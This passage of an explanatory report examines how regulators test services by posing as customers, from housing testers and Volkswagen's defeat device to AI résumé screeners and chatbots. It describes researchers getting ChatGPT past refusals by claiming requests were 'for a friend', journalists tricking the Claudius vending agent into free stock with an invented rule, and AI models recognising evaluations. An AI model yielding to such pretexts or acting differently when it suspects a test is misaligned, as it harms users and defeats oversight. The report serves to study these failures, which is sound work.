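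The objection is serious for an economist trying to measure prejudice or predict what would happen with different applicants, but it matters less for a regulator. If researchers assign names at random and employers contact fewer applicants with Black names, the names caused the difference in treatment. US law forbids employers to treat people differently because of race, even if they believe one group is less predictable.

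### Testers in court, and who pays them

In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a tester who is lied to about available housing can sue, even if she never meant to rent. A company in Virginia had told a Black tester that it had no apartments available, while telling a white tester that it did. The Fair Housing Act gives every person a right to truthful information about available housing, so the lie itself harmed the Black tester. The white tester, who had heard the truth, could not sue on that ground.

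The court also let the fair housing group that organised the tests sue for the harm to its own work. In 2024 the court called *Havens* an unusual case and declined to extend that reasoning to other kinds of organisation.

In employment, by contrast, Kline and colleagues describe the legal standing of testing organisations as unresolved. Statistical results from a correspondence study might not win a case alone, but they could help an agency decide where to investigate. HUD treats its own research similarly. Its contracts for recent studies bar results about particular landlords or agents from being used as evidence in court, but HUD can use them to choose where to send enforcement testers.

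Private non-profit groups do much of that enforcement testing, partly with federal money. In 2012, HUD awarded nearly $41.2 million to 99 organisations for investigations and other help for people who suspected discrimination, according to RISMedia's *HUD Awards More than $40 Million to Combat Housing Discrimination* (2012).

In February 2025, HUD cancelled 78 grants to 66 such groups, worth about $30 million. Four of the groups sued. In March, a federal judge in Massachusetts ordered HUD to restore the grants, then lifted the order in April after the Supreme Court sided with the government in a similar dispute over education grants. The administration's fiscal 2026 budget proposed ending the competitive grants.

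Complaints would probably not rise if testing were cut, because the people affected can't see the difference in treatment. Less testing could also weaken deterrence, which Turner and colleagues count among the benefits of testing. On Long Island, Newsday found that the authorities had done no significant testing of the 27,000 licensed agents for almost a decade.

### When software reads the applications

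Many employers use software to sort applications before a person reads them. In the study of 108 companies, racial gaps were similar whichever firm supplied the employer's hiring website, so screening algorithms probably did not explain why some employers discriminated more than others. But the experiment ended in April 2021, before employers could use today's AI language models.

A language model is in some ways an ideal subject for a correspondence study. A researcher can submit the same résumé twice, changing only the name, without waiting a day to avoid suspicion. The job can't go to someone else between the two applications, and thousands of repetitions cost little. Researchers can use the same approach to look for personalised prices online.

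Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington ran paired tests in 2024 on three models that convert text into numbers, so that software can rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. They put names associated with different groups on more than 500 real résumés and compared the résumés with job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85 percent of the comparisons between groups, and female-associated names in only 11 percent. These percentages count statistically significant differences of any size, and with enough résumés even a tiny gap becomes significant.

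In a 2025 study, Jiafu An and colleagues gave five language models about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities and asked them to score each one. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and Black men lower. If an employer hired everyone above a fixed score, the differences would change an applicant's chances by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. That is about the size of the racial gap at the 108 companies, although those companies were only deciding whom to contact.

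Also in 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks made the task more realistic by adding details such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Models that had shown little bias in simpler tests favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percent.

The three studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. But certifying a model as fair after one test is risky, since a few sentences of instructions can create a bias or perhaps reverse it. All three studies tested models directly, outside any employer's hiring system. In real hiring, the employer adds its own instructions and cut-off score, which outsiders usually can't see. Testing that combination would require sending paired applications through the employer's website, as the researchers did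 with the 108 companies, and repeating the test when the employer changes the model or its instructions.

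## Online and AI-run services tested by people posing as users

An online shop can show two customers different prices for the same item, and neither will know unless they compare screens. In September 2025, volunteers in the United States compared the prices they saw on Instacart, a service that sells groceries from other companies' stores for delivery or collection. Instacart had bought Eversight, a pricing software company, in 2022, and it told retailers on its website that shoppers would not know they were in a price experiment.

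### The same basket at the same moment

*Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests, each at a different Safeway or Target store. The think tank Groundwork Collaborative ran the study with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, a non-profit journalism organisation. In four of the tests, volunteers joined an hour-long video call, opened Instacart and chose the same store. With researchers guiding them, they added the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets. At the end, they took screenshots of the prices and left without buying anything.

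The researchers received data from 437 people but could use only 193 submissions. Other volunteers left out items, picked the wrong size of box or chose the wrong branch. Trained mystery shoppers would probably make these mistakes less often.

Shoppers saw more than one price for 74 percent of the items. For these items, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. Whole baskets differed by about 7 percent. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same groceries cost $114.34 for some shoppers and $123.93 for others.

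Groundwork Collaborative estimates that such differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, which is 7 percent of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a household spends on groceries. But the 7 percent seems to be the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive basket. A household would lose that much only if it always saw the highest prices instead of the lowest. If Instacart assigns prices at random, as it says, the high and low prices a regular customer sees should partly offset each other.

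The researchers found no clear link between who paid more and age, income, race, gender or past use of Instacart, although a small effect would be hard to detect with 193 people. The shoppers' location doesn't explain the price gaps either. In the fifth test, 14 volunteers sat in one conference room in Washington, D.C., and the results looked the same as in the other tests.

Researchers in the housing tests tried to subtract differences due to chance, but the finding at Instacart was that such differences existed. A paired test with one Black and one white shopper, repeated many times, would have shown a net difference near zero and could have missed the experiment.

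A single shopper would have seen one believable price for each item. Going back an hour later would not have settled the matter, because a shop may simply have changed its prices in between. Even two people shopping together could easily have noticed nothing. In Seattle, 62 percent of the volunteers saw a box of Wheat Thins crackers at $4.89, 22 percent at $4.69, 8 percent at $4.31 and 8 percent at $3.99. The chance that two random shoppers see the same price is the sum of the squared shares:

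0.62² + 0.22² + 0.08² + 0.08² = 0.45

Two shoppers would therefore have found no difference 45 percent of the time. Researchers would need 36 shoppers for a 95 percent chance of including someone who saw the lowest price. The online tests averaged about 45 usable submissions per store.

Instacart told the researchers that its price tests were short, random and limited to 10 retailers, and did not use personal data. It also said most customers see the standard price. Most of the Seattle volunteers saw the same price for the crackers, but it was the highest of the four prices.

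The screenshots could not show who had set the prices. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge to cover its own costs, and that it had been testing how large that charge should be.

Instacart ended the programme on 22 December 2025. It was meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay, according to Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). By then the company faced an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025).

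### Invented applicants for health insurance

The Instacart volunteers were customers the company was willing to serve. To find out whether a service turns away ineligible customers, testers have to send one, as in the test purchases of tobacco. GAO has used this method on the federal health insurance marketplace, where people in more than half of US states can buy insurance, many with subsidized premiums.

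The marketplace is automated but does not depend on AI. Software compares each application with government records, such as tax and social security data. If something doesn't match, the marketplace is supposed to ask the applicant for documents.

In October 2024, GAO applied for health insurance for four fictitious people, using Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. The marketplace approved fully subsidised coverage for all four, at a cost of about $2,350 a month. The table is based on preliminary results in GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025).

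| Invented applicant | Proof of identity | Other evidence requested | What GAO sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, through the website | Fake documents accepted | Income, citizenship | Nothing |
| 2, through the website | Fake documents accepted | None | Nothing |
| 3, through a broker | No documents requested | Social Security number, income, citizenship | Fake proof of citizenship, accepted |
| 4, through a broker | No documents requested | Social Security number, income, citizenship | Nothing |

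The marketplace told the fourth applicant that it had confirmed their income from the documents they had submitted, although GAO had not submitted any.

In the earlier test, GAO had applied so late in the year that the deadlines for the missing documents fell after the insurance had ended. The test for 2025 gave the marketplace more time to catch the fake applicants. GAO tried to get insurance for 20 invented people, including the four from the earlier test, and the marketplace approved 19. GAO gave up on the other application when the broker stopped responding. The marketplace later cancelled one policy because GAO had not sent proof of citizenship. In September 2025 the other 18 policies were still active and costing more than $10,000 a month in subsidies.

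GAO had made up every applicant, so it knew how many failures there were to find. By September, the marketplace had caught one of the 19 fictitious applicants it had approved, or about 5 percent. With so few cases, the true detection rate for similar applications could be as high as a quarter.

The test can't show how many real policies are fraudulent, and GAO warns against generalising from it. Enrolment data give some idea of the scale. In 2023, more than 29,000 Social Security numbers were each used for over 365 days of subsidised insurance, and one number appeared on more than 125 policies. Typing errors may explain some of these cases, but the undercover test shows that applications with false details can be accepted.

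People also contributed to the weakness. In the two applications made through brokers, the software flagged the invalid Social Security numbers, but the brokers then phoned the marketplace's call centre, without the applicant on the line, and got the applications through. Testers who used only the website would have missed this route. GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (July 2026) found that the federal marketplace still did little to confirm that customers had agreed to what brokers did in their name. The three state marketplaces it examined had stronger controls, such as one-time passcodes.

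Testers using invented applicants can detect only wrongful approvals. Appleby (2026), in *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans*, reported that the government removed about 760,000 people from marketplace plans in an anti-fraud campaign and later reinstated some of them. To measure how often a marketplace wrongly rejects people, testers would need real applicants who qualify.

### Chatbots and invented teenagers

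For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested whether ChatGPT protects young users. Its researchers opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. Bridget was depressed, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each character and recorded conversations lasting up to two hours.

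ChatGPT gave Sophie a dangerously restrictive diet plan within 20 minutes and wrote suicide notes for Bridget within 72 minutes. When it refused a request, the researchers could get an answer by claiming it was for a friend or a presentation.

They then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the API, an interface that lets other software use the model directly. Researchers read the 1,200 replies and labelled 638 of them, or 53 percent, as harmful. Nearly half of the harmful replies also suggested a follow-up.

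The 53 percent is the share of harmful replies to these 60 prompts, which the researchers designed around dangerous subjects, not the share of teenagers' conversations that turn harmful. The 1,200 replies also contain less information than replies to 1,200 different prompts would. If the model had always given harmful answers to 32 of the prompts and never to the other 28, the result would still have been 53 percent, and the repetitions would have added nothing.

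O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. They found that ChatGPT typically warned against risky behaviour, and often mentioned a crisis hotline, but then gave detailed plans. ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, did not directly address the findings but said it was working on better ways to detect emotional distress.

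In October 2025 the campaign group published a smaller test that included a newer model, GPT-5. Futurism reported that 63 of GPT-5's 120 replies were harmful, compared with 52 of 120 for GPT-4o, the model in the first study. The group's chief executive said that OpenAI's upgrade "generates even more potential harm". The evidence for that is weak, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven if the replies were independent.

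OpenAI objected that the researchers had tested GPT-5 through the API instead of the chatbot, which has more safeguards, and that the results did not reflect improvements made in early October. The first objection is a fair criticism of the percentages based on the API, but it does not apply to the original study's recorded conversations, which took place in ChatGPT.

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a later audit, shows how much results can depend on whether chatbots are tested through the API or in the version the public uses. It used AI systems to hold manipulative conversations with several chatbots in both ways. The table shows how often two of the chatbots produced the harmful content in full.

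| Chatbot | Through the API | In the public version |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |

Testing through the API would have made ChatGPT, but not Gemini, look more dangerous than it was for the public. ChatGPT's public version may have done better because of the app's safeguards, because it mostly ran a smaller model than the one the researchers had tested through the API, or both.

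In a study with CNN published in March 2026, the campaign group's researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence and tried ten chatbots in 18 scenarios. Eight of the ten would help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, and only Claude, made by Anthropic, reliably discouraged violence. Meta AI assisted in 97 percent of its responses, ASIS International reported. But in the audit by Steel and colleagues three months later, Meta AI failed in only 5 percent of attempts.

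Both results can be right. The audit covered a wider range of harms and counted only content that a chatbot produced in full, and Meta may have changed its safeguards in between. But a parent or regulator who saw only one figure would be badly misled about how safe Meta AI is.

### A shop run by an AI agent

In late 2025, *Wall Street Journal* journalists tested a vending machine run by Claude without trying to behave like ordinary customers.

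Anthropic had already tried the idea in its San Francisco office, where an AI shopkeeper called Claudius lost money. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes employees goading it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The company then offered the newspaper a newer version, and the experiment began in mid-November, according to the journalist's account republished by To Vima.

Claudius ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, an office messaging service. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own. A second AI agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, according to Futurism's *King Claudius*.

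The journalists talked Claudius into giving away its entire stock. One made up a company rule about disclosing people's identities in the chat, told Claudius it was breaking the rule, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius set every price to zero (FlowingData, 2025). The experiment ended after three weeks.

An ordinary mystery shopper who bought a snack at the listed price would probably have found nothing wrong. The failure appeared because customers tried to cause it, and customers of a real shop would have good reason to try too. A single false claim also changed the prices for everyone, whereas fooling a cashier usually affects only one purchase.

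The test does not measure how much money an AI-run shop would lose to the general public. The journalists knew they were testing a machine, had weeks to experiment and faced no penalty for lying to it. Anthropic has since released models that may be harder to fool. A fair comparison would give the same journalists three weeks to persuade a human shopkeeper to give them free snacks, though a human would probably stop engaging after the first few attempts.

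### What changes when software replaces staff

The FCA's study of basic bank accounts was based on 298 conversations with staff. *Fake Friend* was based on 1,200 replies, collected by sending 60 prompts repeatedly. Repeating a prompt costs very little, but someone still has to judge each reply, which would take 40 hours at two minutes per reply.

Testers need to ask the same question repeatedly because a language model's replies vary at random. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a question 10 percent of the time, a tester who asks once will miss the problem nine times out of ten. Asking 20 times gives an 88 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

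Detecting rare failures takes far more tests. If one in 10,000 conversations goes badly wrong, a tester would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such failure. A service that holds a million conversations a day would produce about 100 of them in that time. Tests are cheap enough to make a sample of 30,000 possible, but only if software can do most of the scoring.

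Replacing staff with software can also make it much easier to test every branch of a business. A bank with 1,000 branches has thousands of employees, and a visit to one branch reveals little about the others. If the same model with the same instructions answered customers in every branch, testing it in one would in effect test it in all. A serious mistake would also be present in every branch.

But regulators should check that customers get the same service. Instacart showed different people different prices on the same platform, and a bank could give its model different instructions for different branches or customers. Testers therefore still need a range of accounts and locations.

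A company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, whereas a bank's staff change gradually. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, says that the update reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80 percent. To check this company-reported figure, outsiders would need results from before and after the change. They could get these only by running the same prompts regularly, because they can't test a version that the company has withdrawn.

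The model can change during a conversation. In a September statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had begun testing a system that could switch individual sensitive messages to a different model. He said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but a tester who relied on that answer would be depending on the system under test to report its own model correctly.

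Testers also see only what reaches the screen. The Instacart volunteers could see their prices but not why they got them, and GAO could not tell from a notice why the marketplace had confirmed an invented income. A regulator can question a bank clerk and compare the answer with what colleagues say, but to learn why software produced a result, it may need the instructions, the logs and access to the people who built the system. A covert test also fails if the service detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, as Uber's and Volkswagen's software did.

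### Language models as mystery shoppers

Regulators can use language models as testers too. DRCF (2026), a summary by a forum of four UK regulators, describes two recent examples.

The FCA ran a short pilot that used language models to look for "sludge", website design that makes tasks such as cancelling a subscription needlessly difficult for customers. Staff normally check for it by clicking through each website themselves. The models took on the roles of different consumers and could carry out many of these checks quickly. But they needed carefully written instructions to give consistent results, and they sometimes misunderstood web pages. The FCA concluded that people still had to review the findings for accuracy.

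The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has gone beyond a pilot and built an AI agent that goes through websites as a customer would and records what happens. Among other things, the agent looks for drip pricing, in which a shop advertises a low price and adds compulsory fees during checkout. This work helped the CMA open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to 100 others.

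Those numbers show that the agent finds cases worth pursuing, but the summary omits how many websites the agent checked, how many of its warnings were false and how many cases it missed.

An example shows why these figures matter. Suppose an agent checks 10,000 websites, 200 of which use drip pricing. It catches 90 percent of those 200 and wrongly flags 3 percent of the rest.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged |
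|---|---|---|
| Uses drip pricing | 180 | 20 |
| Does not | 294 | 9,506 |

Even though the agent classifies 97 percent of all the sites correctly, a regulator that sent letters to all 474 flagged businesses without checking would wrongly accuse 294 of them. Human reviewers could prevent this by looking at the saved pages for those 474 sites, which is much less work than visiting all 10,000.

To estimate how many sites with drip pricing the agent missed, people would also have to check a random sample of the sites it did not flag. The sample would have to be large, because only about one in 476 of those sites uses drip pricing.

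The reviewers should also be able to catch problems that the agent misses. Two AI systems can overlook the same problem, just as two teams of nursing home inspectors can, especially if the systems are built on the same model. A chatbot that treats a piece of dangerous advice as acceptable may also approve it when grading another chatbot's answer. People could measure how often this happens by labeling a random sample of the conversations without seeing the AI's verdicts.

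## Uber and Volkswagen: services that recognised their inspectors

On 5 December 2014, a transport official in Portland, Oregon, booked four cars through Uber's ride-hailing app within half an hour. All four drivers cancelled. Uber had just started operating in the city without a permit, and the city reported the cancellations in its court case against the company. The public learned the reason in March 2017, when the New York Times revealed that Uber was using a software tool called Greyball to avoid officials.

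### How Greyball worked

Uber identified officials by watching how they used the app and tracing their payment cards, according to Fortune (2017). It could then show them a fake version of the app with cars that did not exist. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber tagged 17 accounts in Portland, at least 16 of which belonged to officials, and denied them 29 rides in two weeks. One account made 26 of the 29 requests, the Portland Mercury reported.

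The cancellations alone could not show what Uber was doing. If drivers normally cancelled one booking in ten, four cancellations in a row would happen by chance only once in 10,000 attempts, but traffic or a shortage of drivers could have affected all four bookings. A paired test, in which a colleague with an ordinary account ordered from the same place at the same time, would have helped to rule this out.

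Five days after the New York Times article, Uber said it would stop using Greyball against officials. Portland then investigated whether Uber had continued to evade its inspectors after getting a permit in April 2015. Uber said it had removed the tags on the day the permit began. The city could check this claim against its own inspections.

Since that April, inspectors had carried out more than 3,500 checks on taxis and app-based drivers. In most of the city they posed as customers and ordered app-based rides. At the airport they walked up to waiting drivers, so no app could warn that an inspector was coming. If Uber had been sending its best drivers to officials, drivers ordered through the app should have done better than those at the airport. The Portland Bureau of Transportation found no marked difference between the two groups in how often or why they failed, and the drivers' ages and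 experience were similar.

This is better evidence than Uber's word, although a small difference could have gone unnoticed, and the airport may attract different drivers. The city acknowledged it could not prove Greyball was no longer in use. It closed the investigation in September 2017 without finding further wrongdoing, according to Willamette Week's *City of Portland Concludes Investigation of Uber* (2017). The city's audit had recommended fining companies that try to deceive officials, or suspending or revoking their permits.

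Portland also surveyed 60 other US agencies. Of the 17 that replied, seven had suspected a company of using such software and four said they had evidence. Agencies with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. But only eight of the 17 inspected drivers on the street, and the other nine had little chance of noticing the software.

### Cars that passed in the laboratory

Unlike Uber's software, which recognised the tester, Volkswagen's recognised the test procedure. US regulators measured emissions in a laboratory by running the car on rollers through a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen admitted in a plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice that software in its diesel cars could recognise this schedule. The cars kept their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which are linked to respiratory disease, within the limit during a test, but sometimes emitted 35 times the limit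 on the road.

The measurements that exposed this came from a study with a different purpose. European researchers had found that diesel cars on the road emitted, on average, four to seven times what European limits allowed. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation, hired West Virginia University to measure diesel cars in American driving conditions.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, used portable equipment to measure emissions from three cars on five routes in California: a highway, a mountain road, and city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. WVU Today (2015) confirmed that the two cars with the highest emissions were Volkswagens.

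| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | 15 to 35 times the limit | about half the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | 5 to 20 times the limit | about 40% of the limit |
| C | within the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | no result reported |

Car B also made a trip of nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, averaging six times the limit. It met the limit on flat stretches at a steady highway speed, so a short drive on a flat highway could have missed the problem.

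Both Volkswagens passed the official test, so they were not simply broken, and the researchers had checked their portable equipment against laboratory instruments. Unusual driving was an unlikely explanation on one of the city routes, which closely followed the Los Angeles streets on which regulators had originally based the official schedule. The cars carried 150 to 180 kg more than the laboratory test assumes, but the extra weight could hardly multiply emissions by 15. The road tests also began with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones.

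The road test worked because the software was programmed to recognise the speed schedule of a laboratory test, and ordinary driving did not match it. The main laboratory test covers about 18 km in 31 minutes. Volkswagen's engineers knew its speeds in advance, but not where the researchers would drive or what traffic they would meet.

### From a discrepancy to an admission

The road measurements showed that something was wrong but didn't reveal the cause. Car C's result on the mountain road was also well above the limit, and the researchers drew conclusions only about the three cars. Regulators took another 17 months to learn the cause.

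Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. According to the agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, supervisors decided to appear cooperative while hiding the software. Their staff falsely blamed the results on causes such as driving patterns and offered regulators technical fixes. In March 2015, employees of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, told California's regulator that cars with a larger engine did not have the problem. The regulator approved those cars for sale the next day, but they also contained software that cheated the test.

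The regulators' one strong means of pressure was to threaten not to approve the 2016 models. In August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told California officials that some cars treated their emissions differently in the laboratory than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating in September. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits the university's study with prompting the investigation.

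The study was cheap for what it uncovered. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,387, or 12 cents for each of the roughly 585,000 US cars found to have the software. That figure excludes the cost of the regulators' investigation.

Whether a discrepancy like this proves a violation depends on the law. In the United States, a device that weakens emission controls in normal driving can be illegal even if it does not detect tests, unless an exception applies, such as protecting the engine. In 2026, the English High Court considered claims by about 1.6 million people against several other carmakers. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that the court adopted a narrower definition, under which an illegal device must be intended to make the controls work differently when it senses the test. Proving a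 violation under that definition requires evidence of how the car's software works, in addition to high emissions on the road. The trial examined 20 sample vehicles, and the carmakers won on most points, although Solicitors Journal's *High Court ruling leaves car owners uncertain* reports that the judge found prohibited devices in three models.

### A test that the service can recognise

Both companies treated tests differently from ordinary use. A test measures what customers get only while the service can't tell the two apart. If a service behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, the effect is easy to calculate:

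failure rate in tests = failure rate when unsuspecting × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a service fails 20 percent of the people it takes for ordinary customers and none of those it takes for testers. If it recognises 90 percent of testers and mistakes 5 percent of ordinary customers for testers, testers will see a failure rate of 2 percent while customers experience 19 percent, and running more tests would not close this gap.

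If the same service also mistook 90 percent of its customers for testers, its customers overall would experience the same 2 percent failure rate as the testers, and the test would be accurate.

Such mistakes can be expensive for a company that cheats. Around 2012, parts began to fail in some Volkswagens. Engineers suspected that the software was mistaking ordinary driving for a test and leaving the cars in test mode, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also made it check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody turns it when a car is on rollers.

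A bank clerk who spots a mystery shopper usually affects only that visit, and the guard who warned miners at Upper Big Branch protected only one mine. Software can check every customer at once for signs of an inspection. Uber used Greyball in several countries, and Volkswagen used maintenance updates to add the steering-wheel check to cars that customers already owned, telling them the update would improve their cars.

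Recent AI models can also often distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to do this. All performed well above chance, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, but it also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

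### Making a test look ordinary

Testers need to disguise whatever the service checks. Uber checked who was ordering, so an official could not avoid detection by requesting an ordinary ride. A test ride ordered by an ordinary customer would probably have gone undetected.

The university tested two Volkswagens, one rented and one from a private owner. Both passed in the laboratory, and only ordinary driving revealed the problem, so using an ordinary customer's car was not enough. An AI-run service could look at both the account and the request, so a convincing test may need a real customer with a real reason to use the service.

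Regulators can also make official tests less predictable. By 2014, a European Commission working group was considering road tests and laboratory tests with random speeds. Random speeds would have stopped Volkswagen's software from recognising the test by its published speed schedule, but the car would still have been on rollers with its steering wheel straight. After the scandal, the US Environmental Protection Agency told all carmakers that it was adding tests to look for software like Volkswagen's, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015).

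Test accounts become easier to recognise the more they are used. Suppose each test carries a 5 percent chance that the service will flag the account from then on. If a regulator runs 100 tests from five accounts, 20 from each, about 64 tests will receive ordinary treatment. If it spreads them over 50 accounts, about 98 will. But the regulator then needs 50 people, or 50 convincing invented identities with addresses, payment cards and a history of normal use.

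### The cost of using real customers

Real customers already have that history, as the Instacart volunteers did, but using them raises problems of consent and privacy. Someone who lets a regulator read their conversations with a bank's chatbot may reveal much more than someone who lends a car for a week, including their debts, their health and things told to them in confidence by relatives who have not agreed to share them. Removing the personal details helps protect privacy, but those details may be what caused the service to treat the customer badly.

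The failures that customers help to detect can also harm them. A person in crisis might follow a chatbot's dangerous advice, which a tester posing as one could ignore. For such services, it is safer to ask customers for records of past conversations. Customers had no reason to behave unnaturally in those conversations, but people who had a bad experience may be more willing to share their records, so the sample could overstate the failure rate.

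Recruiting people and getting their consent also takes time, and a company may replace its AI model before the regulator has finished. Some tests, such as those that sent ineligible applicants to the US health insurance marketplace, still need invented customers.

A regulator could therefore run most of its tests with invented customers and use a smaller number of real ones to check whether the service treats both groups alike. In the earlier example, the failure rate for invented customers was 2 percent. If real customers had the same rate, the chance of five or more failures among 50 of them would be only 0.3 percent. If their true rate was 19 percent, the chance would be 97 percent. Fifty people would be enough to reveal a gap that large, but a smaller gap would require many more. The two groups would also need to make similar requests, or the requests might explain the difference, rather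 than the service recognising its inspectors.

AI developers can compare tests with real use on a larger scale because they have records of both. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model's output states that it is being tested in safety tests and in real use. A much higher rate in the tests would suggest that they are unrealistic. A similar rate is only weakly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The company being judged holds the records of real use, and outside regulators usually lack them.

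## Detection, cost and staffing compared, and what auditing AI-run services would take

A regulator that wants to test AI-run services must decide how many people to hire and what they should do. The earlier cases give some idea of what observers find for a given amount of effort. A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

| Case | Who observes | Notice | What they found | Known gaps | Coverage | Staff | Cost |
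|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US restaurants | Health inspector | None, or a video appointment | About twice as many test-based violations without notice (Maricopa) | – | 1 to 3 visits a year (Los Angeles) | – | – |
| Foreign food factories | FDA investigator | Usually given | – | – | Under 1% a year | 20 specialists in 2024 | $38,700 per inspection |
| US nursing homes | Up to 5 inspectors | None, but predictable timing | 5.5 deficiencies per inspection | Roughly a third of deficiencies | 87% of homes in about 15 months | 24.5 inspector-days on site | About $7,000 in basic pay on site |
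| Danish hospitals | Nurse and doctor | None for 12 of 23 | Failures in 4.0% of measurements without notice, 3.5% with | – | 23 of 30 public hospitals, once | 2 people, 3 days | – |
| Dutch care homes | Mystery guests | Covert | Problems with buildings and atmosphere | Medicines, care plans | 22 homes | 2 people, 2 to 3 hours | – |
| Winterbourne View | Undercover reporter | Covert | Abuse that inspections had missed | – | 1 hospital | About 25 working days | – |
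| US workplaces | OSHA inspector | None | 0.8 to 2.4 serious injuries prevented per inspection | Injuries that employers don't report | About 0.5% a year | 618 federal inspectors | About $3,400 per inspection |
| US tobacco shops | Under-age buyer with inspector | Covert | Violations in 10% of all inspections | Shops that sell only now and then | 74% of retailers in ten years | – | Under $400 per inspection |
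| British basic bank accounts | Mystery shopper | Covert | 34% of contacts poor or very poor | Everything after the first contact | 298 contacts, 9 providers | – | – |
| US housing | Two matched testers | Covert | Black renters heard about 11.4% fewer units | Unadvertised homes, later stages | 8,047 tests, 28 areas | 2 testers per test | About $1,100 per test |
| US hiring | Invented applicants | Covert | 2.1-point racial gap in contacts | Interviews, job offers | 108 companies | – | – |
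| US health insurance marketplace | Invented applicants | Covert | Approval for 19 of 20 | Wrongful rejections | 20 applications | – | – |
| ChatGPT | Researchers posing as teenagers | Covert | 53% of replies harmful | How often real teenagers get such replies | 60 prompts, 20 times each | – | – |
| Volkswagen diesels | University researchers | None | Up to 35 times the emissions limit | The cause | 2 cars | – | About $69,387 for the whole study |

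The findings can't be used to rank the methods, because they measure different things. The percentages for tobacco, banks and ChatGPT are shares of encounters, and the testers chose the shops, characters and prompts partly because they expected problems there. The workplace figure measures how a visit affected later injuries, not the number of hazards. Only the nursing home findings include even a rough estimate of the share of failures inspectors missed, because a second team regularly checked the first team's work.

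Coverage is easier to compare in visits per year. A US tobacco retailer gets about 0.3 inspections a year, nearly 60 times as many as an average workplace under federal OSHA. The costs are harder to compare because the figures cover different expenses. The nursing home figure includes only basic pay for the days on site, the tobacco figure leaves out the FDA's own staff, and the housing figure includes research design and analysis.

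Staff time is a better basis for comparison. An OSHA inspector carried out about 40 inspections a year, or one every 5.5 working days, including travel and paperwork. A nursing home inspection takes more than four times as much staff time, even counting only the work on site. The Dutch mystery guests needed less than a day per home, but they couldn't check the medicines.

### How many tests are enough?

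Suppose testers pose as customers of an AI-run service 300 times and find no failure. If the service failed 1 percent of its customers, the chance of 300 clean tests in a row would be:

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

If 300 random tests find no failures, the testers can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 percent. After n random tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n, so 3,000 clean tests lower it to 0.1 percent. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw during a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

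The formula doesn't include the number of customers, so a service with 10 million customers needs the same 300 tests as one with 100,000. Fewer tests are needed only when the sample is a large share of all conversations. If a service held just 1,000 conversations and ten went wrong, about 260 tests would be enough. But a failure rate of 0.9 percent affects 900 people at the smaller service and 90,000 at the larger, so a regulator may reasonably want a stricter limit for the larger one.

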